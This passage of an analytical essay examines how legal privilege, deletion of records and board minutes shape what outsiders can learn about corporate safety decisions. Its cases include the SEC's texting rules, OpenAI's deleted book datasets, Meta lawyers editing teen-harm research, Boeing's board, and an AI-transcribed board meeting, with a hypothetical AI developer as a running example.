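A recent case shows how much easier it is to bring a record-keeping charge than a fraud charge. The SEC accused Arete Wealth Management of securities fraud and of failing to keep messages. A federal judge in Illinois dismissed a claim that two Arete representatives had committed fraud by hiding their conduct in off-channel messages, but let the record-keeping charge go ahead, according to Choe and Patrone (2026), two lawyers at the firm Milbank. Arete had argued that the rule's phrase "business as such" was too vague to enforce and that no court had ever interpreted it, according to the version of their article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026). It also pointed out that even some SEC commissioners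 disliked how the agency had used the rule. The judge replied that "as of now, the rules say what they say".

The record-keeping rules may soon change. Paul Atkins, who became chair of the SEC in 2025, has criticised his predecessors' settlements, and the large fines have stopped. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the agency planned two record-keeping proposals for October, one of which would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such". FINRA, the industry's own regulator, has continued to act in smaller cases. MirrorWeb, a vendor with an interest in the subject, mentions a Wells Fargo broker who was punished for sending off-channel texts and then deleting them, and another person whom FINRA had barred from the industry by January 2026.

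Trade groups have welcomed the change. In *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century*, published in May 2026, the Investment Company Institute called the earlier penalties "vastly disproportionate" and praised Atkins for concentrating on harm to investors. According to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules*, SIFMA, which represents broker-dealers, objects that the SEC punishes firms even when they have tried in good faith to comply. It wants protection for firms with a reasonable system for keeping messages, so that losing one item would not by itself suggest the system was inadequate.

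SIFMA's proposal seems reasonable for isolated lapses, since no bank can read every employee's private phone. The argument about harm is weaker, because if the SEC had to show that missing messages had hurt investors, the firms that had lost the most evidence would be the hardest to punish. There is also some sign that the fines worked. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* credits them with making firms take record-keeping more seriously, although bankers can still avoid leaving a record by telephoning.

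### OpenAI's deleted books

OpenAI's best-known dispute over deletion involves training data and concerns copyright rather than safety. In 2018 an employee downloaded books from Library Genesis, an online library of pirated copies. OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and deleted in mid-2022. Authors who later sued wanted to know why OpenAI had deleted the datasets. If it did so because it knew the books were illegal, the authors could use that to show wilful infringement, for which damages can reach $150,000 per work.

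OpenAI's account of the deletion changed several times, according to Stein (2026), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*:

- In March and April 2024, its lawyers wrote that it had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use", before anyone had sued.
- In January 2025, Michael Trinh, an in-house lawyer who testified on the company's behalf, said that lawyers had been involved in the decision. OpenAI's counsel told him not to answer further questions.
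- In June 2025, OpenAI tried to withdraw the two letters and replace them with versions that did not mention non-use.
- In July 2025, it told the authors that it did not believe there were any reasons for the deletion that were not privileged.

On 24 November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived privilege over its lawyers' messages from 2022 about the deletion, and over those that mentioned Library Genesis. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* reports that she thought it "strains credulity" that all the reasons for the deletion were privileged. She held that a company could not give a reason for its conduct and then claim privilege over that reason. She also held that OpenAI had put its good faith in dispute by denying that it had infringed wilfully.

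OpenAI objected to Wang's ruling before Judge Sidney Stein, who supervises the case in New York. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reports that he said at a January hearing that the company's wavering was "not a good look". But on 6 February 2026 he set the ruling aside, so OpenAI did not have to hand over the messages.

Citing the Sixth Circuit's FirstEnergy decision, Stein reasoned that the words "due to non-use" revealed no legal advice, and that a company cannot waive privilege by disclosing something that was never privileged. He accepted that OpenAI had expressed itself badly and that its counsel had improperly stopped Trinh from answering a factual question. But he found that OpenAI had consistently claimed privilege over its conversations with lawyers, and that it could deny acting wilfully without arguing that it had believed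 its conduct was lawful.

OpenAI promised not to argue at trial that it had believed in good faith that its conduct was legal. If an employee testifies to that belief, OpenAI could lose legal privilege over its lawyers' messages.

Stein's decision is sound on privilege, but it limits what the authors can learn. They can ask whether the datasets were in use, who took part in the decision to delete them and when, but they can't find out if the real reason was a lawyer's warning. Similarly, if Larkfield deleted the version of its model that had failed the tests, outsiders could establish when it did so and who approved the deletion. They could not read the lawyers' advice, and nobody could rerun the tests on that version.

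OpenAI did better than that. It later recovered versions of both datasets and gave them to the authors. The authors say the copies are incomplete, but they can still examine much of the data the models learned from, which matters more for some purposes than why OpenAI removed it.

The deletion came before any lawsuit, but the duty to preserve evidence can begin once a lawsuit is foreseeable. The writers suing OpenAI argued that it had acted in the face of "substantial legal uncertainty". Both judges found this insufficient to apply the crime-fraud exception to the messages, and neither had to decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen the lawsuits. OpenAI's position is slightly awkward, because insisting that the deletion was a matter for lawyers raises the question of what worried those lawyers. They may only have been advising on how to comply with the law.

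Deleting the books may also have been the right thing to do. After Wang's ruling, the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) pointed out that Judge William Alsup, in a similar case against Anthropic, had faulted the company for keeping pirated books permanently. An AI company can therefore get into trouble for keeping data as well as for deleting it. It could avoid some of the difficulty by recording what it deleted and why when it deletes it, in a note not written for a lawyer.

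### Greg Brockman's journal

Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept a private journal, though no rule required him to. It came to light in Musk's lawsuit, and in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce it in the copyright case too, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Sutskever sent his memo about Altman by disappearing email, and it survived only because somebody kept a copy.

Other executives may well conclude from the order that they should not keep a journal. In *Upjohn*, the Supreme Court had the same worry that lawyers would write less down if opposing counsel could obtain their files. But Brockman's journal was not a request for legal advice, and no general privilege covers private reflections about work.

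In the same ruling, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two sets of ChatGPT logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, once the two sides had agreed how to remove details that could identify users. She also found that OpenAI had not properly prepared Vinnie Monaco, an employee it had chosen to testify on its behalf. His answers and the lawyers' objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. When a company has deleted its records, a witness like Monaco may be its opponents' only remaining source.

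## Lawyers and child-safety research at Meta

At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, researchers say lawyers intervened while studies of harm to young users were under way or before they began, whereas Google deleted messages that its staff had already written. The Meta researchers took their complaint to the US Senate in September 2025. By August 2026, four judges had considered whether Meta could keep its lawyers' role in the research secret, and they disagreed.

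### What the researchers told the Senate

Six current and former Meta employees made disclosures to Congress. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified on 9 September 2025. Both had studied the safety of Meta's virtual reality (VR) headsets. They said Meta tightened its control of research after Frances Haugen, an earlier whistleblower, told Congress in 2021 that the company's products were harming teenagers' mental health.

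In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn wrote that researchers on sensitive subjects needed a lawyer's approval for their plans, data and reports at every stage. He alleged that Meta stopped studies it thought too risky, softened or erased findings, and destroyed recordings and notes. In his early VR research, 44% of users reported some kind of harm in the previous three weeks. He wrote that Meta then removed the questions about psychological harm because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. He also wrote that research in Germany found that children using the headsets had faced demands for nude photos and sex acts, and that Meta told him to erase the evidence.

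Savage (2025) says in *Statement of Cayce Savage* that a "legal counterpart" told her what she could and could not research. The lawyer checked that her reports would not create "risk" for Meta if they became public. She could not tell senators what percentage of children were harmed in VR, because Meta had not allowed her to find out.

Meta denied the allegations. Its spokesperson, Dani Lever, said they relied on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Lever added that since early 2022 Meta had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in Reality Labs, its VR division. She also said Meta had no "blanket prohibition" on research about children under 13. Sattizahn (2025) replied that none of the six had alleged such a ban. In written answers to the senators, Savage (2025) quoted Meta's position that its lawyers had long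 worked with research teams and that this was not controversial.

Much of this denial is compatible with the allegations. The number of studies Meta approved does not show how many it refused or which questions it cut. The claim that Meta destroyed recordings is more serious. It is also harder to check, because if it is true, the researchers' memories may be the best evidence left.

### The crime-fraud ruling in Washington

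The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it had broken the District's consumer protection law. The District's lawyers found that four of the documents Meta handed over contained chats between researchers about legal advice. They alerted Meta, which asserted privilege and demanded the four documents back. The District asked Judge Yvonne Williams to rule that they were not privileged. It filed a transcript of the Senate hearing in support, according to MLex's *DC AG says Meta whistleblower supports motion for finding of no privilege* (2025).

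Williams read the documents in private and ruled for the District on 23 October 2025, in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. The chats dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced related lawsuits in federal court. She described them as follows:

- In the first two, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of their research showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it.
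- In the third, they discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health.
- In the fourth, they discussed legal advice on a presentation to executives about the harmful content teenagers saw.

The District argued that Meta had waived privilege when an executive publicly denied that the company buried unwelcome research. Williams disagreed, because the executive had not revealed any legal advice and Meta had not used his statement to gain an advantage in court.

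The District won on the crime-fraud exception. It had to show probable cause that Meta had consulted its lawyers for help with a crime or fraud and had misused their advice. Probable cause requires only enough evidence to convince a reasonable and prudent person. Courts in the District also apply the exception to other misconduct that is "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". Williams found probable cause that Meta had "sought and heeded" advice on how to "obfuscate its potential liability". She added in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had actually done so.

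Meta did not dispute the accuracy of the chats. It argued that the District had not shown probable cause and said publicly that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. In January 2026 Williams refused to reconsider. *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) reports that she accused Meta of trying to recharacterize the chats by "sleight of hand".

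Meta then asked the District's appeals court for a writ of mandamus, an order correcting a lower court in the middle of a case. Two business groups supported Meta in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce* (2026). They argued that almost any advice on reducing legal risk could "obfuscate" liability. They also objected to a second reason Williams had given in January, that the chats were direct evidence of consumer fraud. They wrote that, by this logic, a company would lose its privilege whenever someone accused it of fraud.

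Both are good points, and "obfuscate" is too vague a test. But the business groups' examples mostly involve a lawyer correcting loose wording, such as one employee's speculation presented as the company's conclusion. That is different from advising researchers to remove a finding because investigators might use it.

The appeals court denied Meta's petition on 16 July 2026, finding no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The lower court's ruling therefore stands, but the appeals court did not have to decide whether it was right.

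### Two California judges who disagreed

Other plaintiffs showed the same four documents to Magistrate Judge Peter Kang, who handles disputes over evidence in the federal lawsuits in California. On 12 January 2026 he declined to apply the crime-fraud exception. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains his reasoning in detail. Kang agreed that privilege may not protect a lawyer's advice to destroy evidence or alter it irreversibly. But he found that Meta had done neither, because it still had versions of the research from before and after the lawyers' advice.

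In the first two documents, the researchers discussed changing the proposal for a study called MYST, but one wrote that they "ultimately" had not changed the wording. If so, Williams went too far in writing that Meta had "heeded" that advice. The slides in the fourth document did change. Kang ordered Meta to produce the earlier versions, which it had kept but not yet given to the plaintiffs, and allowed the plaintiffs to raise the issue again if any turned out not to exist. Meta therefore seems to have been right that it had destroyed nothing here, but the plaintiffs needed a court order to see what the lawyers had changed.

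Kang also had evidence, including sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had refused to consider. He was also applying different law. According to the Chamber's brief, some courts require proof that a crime or fraud is more likely than not. The brief cites a decision by the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind Kang.

Three days later Carolyn Kuhl, a state judge in Los Angeles, also rejected the crime-fraud argument. The brief quotes her view that privilege covers a lawyer's advice on how to direct future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it, as long as the company does not destroy the evidence or conceal it in litigation. Meta's opponents could still tell a jury what the research found and that Meta had not published it.

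State attorneys general again asked Kang to reject Meta's privilege claims over the slides. On 18 May he ordered Meta to produce the original version but kept the messages about the lawyers' advice privileged, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

### The states' trial in Oakland

Twenty-nine states sued Meta together in 2023, and the claims of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial first, in August 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had presided over Musk's case against OpenAI that spring, presided. The states wanted Sattizahn to testify that in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings, and Meta claimed privilege over his conversations with them.

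On 21 August she refused to block his testimony as a whole. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) quotes her as saying that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are "business advice" and "not protected". She would not uphold a privilege claim when "a lawyer with a business hat on told him to change things". But she protected one exhibit that consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion, and doubted that Sattizahn's work on VR was relevant to a case about Instagram and Facebook.

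She relied on the Ninth Circuit's test, which is based on the primary purpose of a communication. Meta would have had a better argument under the D.C. Circuit's KBR test, since avoiding liability was presumably at least one significant purpose of its lawyers' comments.

Law360's *Meta Atty 'Absolutely Wrong' On Client Privilege, Judge Warns* reports that Gonzalez Rogers also criticised a Meta lawyer's understanding of the rules. On 24 August the states asked her to make Meta review all its privilege claims again. They argued that it was "logically impossible" for Meta to have described the wrong standard in only one document, according to Law360's *AGs Want Meta's Privilege Claims Reviewed In Bellwether Trial*.

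The next day she overruled Kang on one document, a chat of 7 July 2023, and removed the redactions because she thought the lawyers had given business advice. The chat's date and subject match the fourth document in the District's case. According to MLex (2026), the jury then saw that an Instagram team had prepared slides for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Max Eulenstein, its head of product, and that at least six lawyers had edited them. The lawyers removed figures showing that teenagers saw content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the adult rate, and content about bullying, suicide and self-harm at 1.5 times the adult rate.

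One employee, Meagan Palatino, guessed that the lawyers did not want "a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify. Her guess is weak evidence of their motives, but she had also copied into the chat an in-house lawyer's instruction to have the slides "buttoned up" so that they would create no "litigation exposure risk for Max or Adam".

Mosseri testified that this was "all news to me" and that legal review was meant to give executives the best possible information. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, said his team had moved the deleted material to later slides and that the meeting had led to new protections for teenagers. Anyone with both versions of the slides can check whether the material was moved, which is a good argument for Kang's insistence on producing them.

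The jury never weighed this evidence. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Meta agreed on 26 August to pay $17 billion and add safety features to settle claims by 47 states. The deal came before Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, could testify, and apparently before Gonzalez Rogers had ruled on the request for a full review.

### How judges read disputed documents in private

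When the parties dispute a privilege claim, the judge can ask for an unredacted copy of the document and read it privately, a step called in camera review. The company has to support its claim with evidence, as in the Merck case. The judge may uphold the claim, reject it, or order the company to produce the document with only the legal advice blacked out. In a copyright case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) reviewed each redaction in a single Meta document.

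The opponent of a privilege claim usually has to argue without seeing the document, using only the privilege log, and Williams found Meta's log inadequate. Unusually, the District's lawyers had read the chats before Meta took them back, so they could describe them to Williams from memory. A judge who reads documents alone can also easily miss context, as the different accounts of the MYST proposal suggest.

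The dispute over four documents lasted eleven months, from the District's motion in August 2025 to the appeals court's ruling. Large companies withhold far more documents than that. People suing Apple complain that it has withheld more than 40,000, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding 11/25/25 Joint Discovery Letter re Apple's Privilege Designations* (2026). Reading that many at the pace of the Merck review would take four years, which is why the judge in that case settled for a sample.

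A judge can also make the company recheck its own privilege claims. In an unrelated case, *Order on Motion to Compel* (2026), the judge read seven documents and upheld the privilege claim for each, then gave a senior member of the defendants' legal team a week to review the other 113 and certify having done so. The states wanted something similar from Meta on a much larger scale. This approach takes the judge little time, and companies do sometimes withdraw claims, as Google did, but it leaves the decision with the side that made the disputed claims.

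### Legal advice and changes to findings

Gonzalez Rogers gave an example of how to separate privileged legal advice from the research itself. In her example, a researcher writes report A, a lawyer privately tells the researcher to change it, and the company publishes the revised version as A1. Even if the lawyer's message is privileged, the researcher can still testify about what was in A.

A lawyer at Larkfield might read a draft safety report and warn that the figure of 12 harmful answers in 100 could lead to a lawsuit. Privilege should protect that warning as legal advice. If the lawyer told the testers to remove the figure before the board saw the report, Gonzalez Rogers would probably call the message business advice and let a jury read it. Kang and Kuhl would probably protect the message, but the hospital could still get the original draft. Williams might apply the crime-fraud exception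 if Larkfield was already facing lawsuits over the model.

This assumes that the testers had a result to change. If the lawyer warned that the test itself was too risky and Larkfield never ran it, the warning would probably be privileged and there would be no earlier draft to produce. A tester could still say that Larkfield had cancelled the test but, like Savage, could not say what it would have shown.

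## Board minutes at Boeing and OpenAI

Meta's lawyers edited slides before the head of Instagram saw them. A company's directors are even further from the research, and managers tell them most of what they know about safety. When shareholders sue over a safety failure, the main evidence of what the directors heard is usually the minutes, the official summary of each board meeting.

Delaware's courts have written most of the law on this. The state where a US company is incorporated sets its directors' duties, wherever the company does business, and many large companies, including Boeing and OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware. Judges on the state's Court of Chancery hear these disputes without a jury.

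### The duty to monitor a central risk

Since the 1996 Caremark case, which involved a healthcare company, Delaware directors have had to make a good-faith effort to oversee their company. Shareholders rarely won claims that directors had breached this duty until Chief Justice Leo Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, applied it to Blue Bell, a company that sold little besides ice cream. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell's products killed three people, and the company had to recall everything it made.

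Jack Marchand, a shareholder, obtained Blue Bell's board records before he sued. Blue Bell received ten positive listeria tests in 2014, but that year's minutes did not mention listeria. In April the directors "briefly" discussed operations at two plants, and in September they heard that a sanitation audit had gone well. According to the complaint, they first discussed listeria in February 2015, two days after the first recall.

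The lower court dismissed Marchand's claim. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside auditors and regular government inspections, so the judge thought Marchand was complaining that the monitoring had worked badly. Strine disagreed because these measures informed the managers, and nothing required the managers to inform the board. Blue Bell had no board committee on food safety and no regular time for discussing it. Directors must at least try to set up a board-level system for monitoring the company's central compliance risks, and Strine called food safety "mission critical" for Blue Bell. Directors who don't try breach their duty of loyalty. Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for breaching that duty.

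Strine was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so he had to draw every reasonable inference in Marchand's favour. The duty is also easier to meet than it may sound. He cited an earlier decision that dismissed a suit against General Motors' directors over the ignition switch, because GM had a system for reporting risks to its board and the shareholders were only arguing that it should have had a better one.

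Although model safety is a central risk for an AI developer, Strine wrote about compliance risks, and Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging ordinary business risks. Blue Bell and Boeing were both subject to detailed safety regulations. If Larkfield released a dangerous model without breaking any law, its directors would have a better defence than Blue Bell's directors had.

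### What Boeing's records left out

Crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Shareholders led by New York State's comptroller and a Colorado pension fund demanded Boeing's board records and received more than 600,000 pages. They then sued the directors on the company's behalf.

On 7 September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the main claim against Boeing's directors proceed in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks. The board set aside no regular time for safety, and managers raised it when they chose to. According to JD Supra, the shareholders complained that the board concentrated on rapid production instead. Boeing's chief executive took a week to email the directors about the first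 crash, which Zurn thought they had treated largely as a public relations problem.

The records showed no safety discussions, so Zurn inferred that the board had held none. A colleague, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster, had explained the logic a year earlier in *Hughes v. Hu*. If a company hands over its board records and they lack a document that an event would normally have produced, a judge may infer at this early stage that the event never happened, because the company has every reason to produce minutes that would clear its directors.

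The inference could still be wrong, since directors may have discussed safety without anyone writing it down. But David Calhoun, Boeing's lead director, had also told newspapers about prompt board action that the records did not support. Zurn took such statements as a sign that the directors knew they had fallen short.

The directors settled the case for $237.5 million, so the inference was never tested at trial. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing itself because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. Boeing also promised to add a director with aviation safety experience and to appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns. The directors did not admit wrongdoing.

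### Detailed minutes and thin ones

After *Marchand*, Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) advised boards to make sure their "efforts and records" showed that critical risks came first. After the Boeing ruling, Weil Gotshal advised directors to document their oversight in records the company could give to shareholders who request them, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021).

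*Another "Minute About Minutes"* (Duane Morris, 2026) discusses two Chancery opinions and warns about discrepancies between a board's minutes and what the company tells its shareholders before a vote. It adds that judges notice how long a board seems to have discussed something and in how much detail, so the minutes should not describe a debate about a minor matter, such as soda brands in the cafeteria, more fully than one about a merger.

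This gives directors a reason to discuss safety as well as to record it, since they need to receive regular safety reports before they can minute them. But it also encourages minutes written mainly to defend the board. A careful lawyer can record that the directors received a safety report, asked questions and discussed the answers for 40 minutes, without including any of the questions.

Directors also have a reason to keep details out of the minutes. They can breach the Caremark duty in a second way, by setting up a monitoring system and then consciously ignoring the problems it finds. If the minutes recorded that Larkfield's directors heard about 12 harmful answers in 100, against a limit of 5, they would prove that the directors knew about the failed test. Recording only that the directors "received an update on model evaluations" would help show that a monitoring system existed without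 proving that they knew of the failure.

Minutes therefore protect directors best when they record the board's procedure in detail but little of the substance. An outsider could use such minutes to check whether the board discussed safety, but would need the slides the directors saw to check whether the head of research told them the truth.

### What shareholders can inspect

Marchand and Boeing's shareholders got their records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets shareholders inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose. Investigating possible wrongdoing is a proper purpose if the shareholder can show some credible basis for suspecting it. Shareholders can use this right before they sue, which is especially useful because a shareholder who sues directors on the company's behalf usually has to state detailed facts before the court will order the company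 to hand over any evidence.

Until 2025, judges decided case by case which company records a shareholder could inspect. In 2019 Strine ruled that a shareholder in the software company Palantir could see emails, because Palantir had conducted some of the relevant business by email and formal papers would not have been enough. He also indicated that a company that kept proper minutes could usually avoid producing its emails.

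Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025, after a court cancelled Elon Musk's pay award at Tesla and Tesla reincorporated in Texas, according to the Delaware law firm Morris James. The amendment limited section 220 to a list of mainly formal documents, including the company's charter and bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, materials given to directors in connection with actions they took, and annual financial statements. Shareholders must also describe the purpose of their request and the records they want with reasonable particularity.

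A court can order a company to produce records beyond the list in two situations. If the company has no minutes, the court can order their functional equivalent, which might include emails. Otherwise, the shareholder must show a compelling need for specific further records and prove by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary and essential to the purpose.

| Larkfield record | Could a shareholder inspect it under the amended law? |
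|---|---|
| Board minutes | Yes, usually without any legal advice |
| Slides the directors saw before voting on the release | Yes |
| Slides they saw for information, with no vote | Arguable, because the list covers materials connected with board actions |
| Emails between the chief executive and directors | Only with a compelling need and clear and convincing evidence, as long as minutes exist |
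| The engineers' chat thread | Only on the same strict terms |

The third row could matter a great deal for safety, since managers often brief a board without asking it to decide anything. The amendment also gives companies a reason to keep minutes of some kind, because shareholders then have a much harder time obtaining emails. Some of the Boeing shareholders' best evidence came from emails, so a similar complaint might be weaker today.

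There are good arguments for the change. Broad inspections are expensive, and shareholders' lawyers sometimes used them to search for a case. A list is also more predictable than a judge's view of what is necessary. But companies' lawyers can also read the list, so they know which kinds of record to avoid creating.

Only shareholders and directors have inspection rights under section 220. Neither a regulator nor the hospital that criminals attacked with Larkfield's model could use section 220.

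### When shareholders and directors can read legal advice

Shareholders can occasionally see privileged material too. In *Garner v. Wolfinbarger* (1970), a federal appeals court reasoned that managers take legal advice for the company's benefit, so they should not always be able to withhold it from shareholders. Shareholders must show good cause, and the judge considers, among other things, how strong their claim is, whether it involves possible crimes, and whether they can get the information elsewhere. It counts against them if the advice concerned the lawsuit itself.

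Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this exception in 2014, in a case about an internal investigation. The New York Times had reported that Walmart's Mexican subsidiary paid bribes and that head office shut down an inquiry into them. Walmart had put the subsidiary's general counsel in charge of the inquiry, although he was among the people accused. A pension fund asked for the records under section 220, and the court ordered Walmart to produce privileged documents about how it had handled the investigation. The fund was challenging the inquiry itself, so it could hardly get the evidence elsewhere.

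The fund's success did not lead to a trial. While it was fighting for the records, other shareholders sued in Arkansas without them and lost, and Delaware's courts later held that this loss also barred the Delaware case. A shareholder today would find such records harder to get, because many of the documents in the Walmart case came from executives' files, which are mostly outside the amended list.

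Directors are in a stronger position because the board's lawyers advise them too. Laster explained the limits on their access to legal advice in *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), after a hotel company's director complained that his colleagues had kept him out of discussions about a refinancing. A company can withhold advice from a director if the director agreed to this beforehand, if the advice was given to an openly formed committee, or if the director has become the company's adversary. Disagreeing with the majority does not make a director an adversary, and colleagues cannot form a committee in secret and later rely on it to withhold advice.

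### How Holden Karnofsky voted

Even formal minutes may not settle what happened. Early in Altman's time as chief executive, OpenAI's board considered creating a "capped profit" company that its nonprofit would own. Holden Karnofsky, a director, objected that the plan severely undervalued the nonprofit. "I can't do that in good faith," he said, according to Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker article, which Zvi quotes.

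According to the reporters, notes made at the time show Karnofsky voting against the plan. A lawyer for the board then said that his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further" whether the structure was legitimate. The reporters wrote that the minutes ended up listing his vote as an abstention, apparently without his consent, and called this a potential falsification of business records. OpenAI told them that several employees remember Karnofsky abstaining, and gave them the minutes, which support this.

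OpenAI's evidence is weaker than it looks, because the accuracy of the minutes is itself in dispute and the employees were recalling a vote from years earlier. The notes were made at the time, but how much they prove depends on who took them. Elsewhere in the article, the reporters relied on notes by Dario Amodei, Karnofsky's brother-in-law, who fell out with Altman and co-founded Anthropic. If these notes were also his, they would deserve some caution. Karnofsky's quoted words fit either version, since a director can object to a plan and then abstain.

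The difference between abstaining and voting against the plan would probably not have changed the outcome, but it matters to anyone reading the minutes later. An abstention could mean a conflict of interest or a lack of information, whereas a vote against the plan would lead a regulator to ask why. Dissent recorded in the minutes can also have legal effect. Under Delaware law, for example, a director can escape liability for an unlawful dividend by having his or her dissent entered there.

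Boards normally approve a meeting's minutes at the next meeting. A record of Karnofsky approving these minutes, or asking for a correction, would be better evidence than anything either side has offered. No shareholder could have used section 220 to get that record from the nonprofit's board at the time, because a nonprofit has no shareholders.

### What OpenAI's restructuring lets two attorneys general see

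State attorneys general supervise charities instead. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments about how OpenAI would oversee safety when they agreed not to oppose its restructuring in October 2025. The Safety and Security Committee stayed with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The chair may attend the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the same safety information as the company's directors. On safety questions, those directors must consider OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' profits.

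Most of this gives information to someone inside OpenAI. Delaware's terms also entitle its attorney general to advance notice of significant governance changes, so the attorney general should learn of any plan to weaken the committee. But that notice would not show how the committee had used its powers. To find out why the committee allowed a particular release, either attorney general's office would probably have to ask for the committee's minutes, and could use its investigative powers if OpenAI refused.

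The Hugging Face breach shows why someone might want to see the committee's minutes. The committee oversaw OpenAI's technical report, which leaves out who approved restarting the tests on 7 July 2026. The minutes could show when the committee first heard about the restart and whether it asked who had approved it. OpenAI could withhold any legal advice in the minutes, but not the date the committee learned of the problem.

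### The AI transcript of a board meeting

In 2026 a Delaware judge could compare a board's minutes with a much fuller record, which is unusual, because Empery Digital, a listed company that held Bitcoin, had let an AI tool transcribe its board meetings. Its shares were trading well below the value of its Bitcoin, and the investment fund ATG bought more than 10% of them. On 2 February the board adopted a rights plan, a defence that made it very costly for any shareholder to own more than 12.5% of the shares.

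According to the official minutes, the board concluded that the plan would protect shareholders while Empery worked to close the gap in its share price. In the AI transcript, the chairman, Ryan Lane, told the directors that the limit would make it "not worth it" for ATG to propose its own candidates for the board. He also called the plan "necessary in order for the board to remain in its position".

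ATG proposed nine candidates anyway. The board rejected them on 26 March, mainly because it suspected ATG of secretly working with another investor, Tice Brown, and because ATG had not disclosed a bet against Bitcoin. In the transcript of the meeting, Lane said he did not "know it to be true" that the two were working together, but called this "narrative" a powerful part of the rejection. The directors also discussed having thrown in "the kitchen sink".

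On 28 August 2026, Vice Chancellor Lori Will ruled for ATG in *ATG Capital Opportunities Fund LP v. Lane*. She quoted the minutes and the transcripts side by side without saying that either deserved more weight. She also cited Lane's trial testimony beside his remarks about the rights plan, so she was not relying on the software transcripts alone.

The transcripts influenced Will's account of the meetings more than they influenced the result. ATG won because Empery's bylaws did not require ATG to disclose what the board said was missing. Will also found the rejection an unreasonable response to the board's worries, which the directors could have explained to the shareholders before the election. She assumed, without deciding, that those worries were genuine. She left ATG's remaining claims, including its request for legal fees over the rights plan, for a later decision. The sharpest difference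 between the minutes and the transcript therefore did not affect this ruling.

The investors had left a poorer record. ATG's founder, Gabi Gliksberg, and Brown had switched from telephone calls to self-deleting Signal messages. Empery's directors asked Will to presume that the lost messages would have proved coordination. She found it unnecessary to decide, because the bylaws did not require ATG to disclose coordination.

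Sidley's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don't Match* (2026) advised companies to decide deliberately when to allow AI transcription and to be particularly cautious about board meetings. It also suggested considering a written policy on who reviews the transcripts and how long the company keeps them. Sidley found no indication in the opinion that anyone had challenged the transcripts' reliability, although AI tools make mistakes.

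Sidley argues for traditional minutes because a board acts by majority, so one director's remark may not be the reason for the board's decision. Directors also need to be able to argue positions they don't hold, and they may stop doing so if software records every word. This is the familiar argument about candour, applied to meetings that may not involve any request for legal advice. It has some force, but Lane's remark about keeping the board in its position was not obviously hypothetical. The directors had approved a plan on his advice, and shareholders saw only the plan's respectable purpose in the official minutes.

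ATG used the transcripts in a full lawsuit. A shareholder making a section 220 request would probably have received only the minutes, since Empery had minutes and the amended list does not include transcripts. If Empery's policy had been to delete transcripts once the directors approved the minutes, and it had done so before anyone expected a dispute, even ATG might never have seen them.

An AI transcript could also replace a missing written report. If Larkfield's board had left transcription on while the law firm delivered its oral findings, a director who joined the following year could read what the lawyers had said, though privilege would probably keep the transcript from the hospital and regulators.

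## Laws that require AI developers to keep safety records

A Delaware judge could read transcripts of Empery's board meetings only because the company had chosen to make them. But California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require large AI developers to keep some written safety records.

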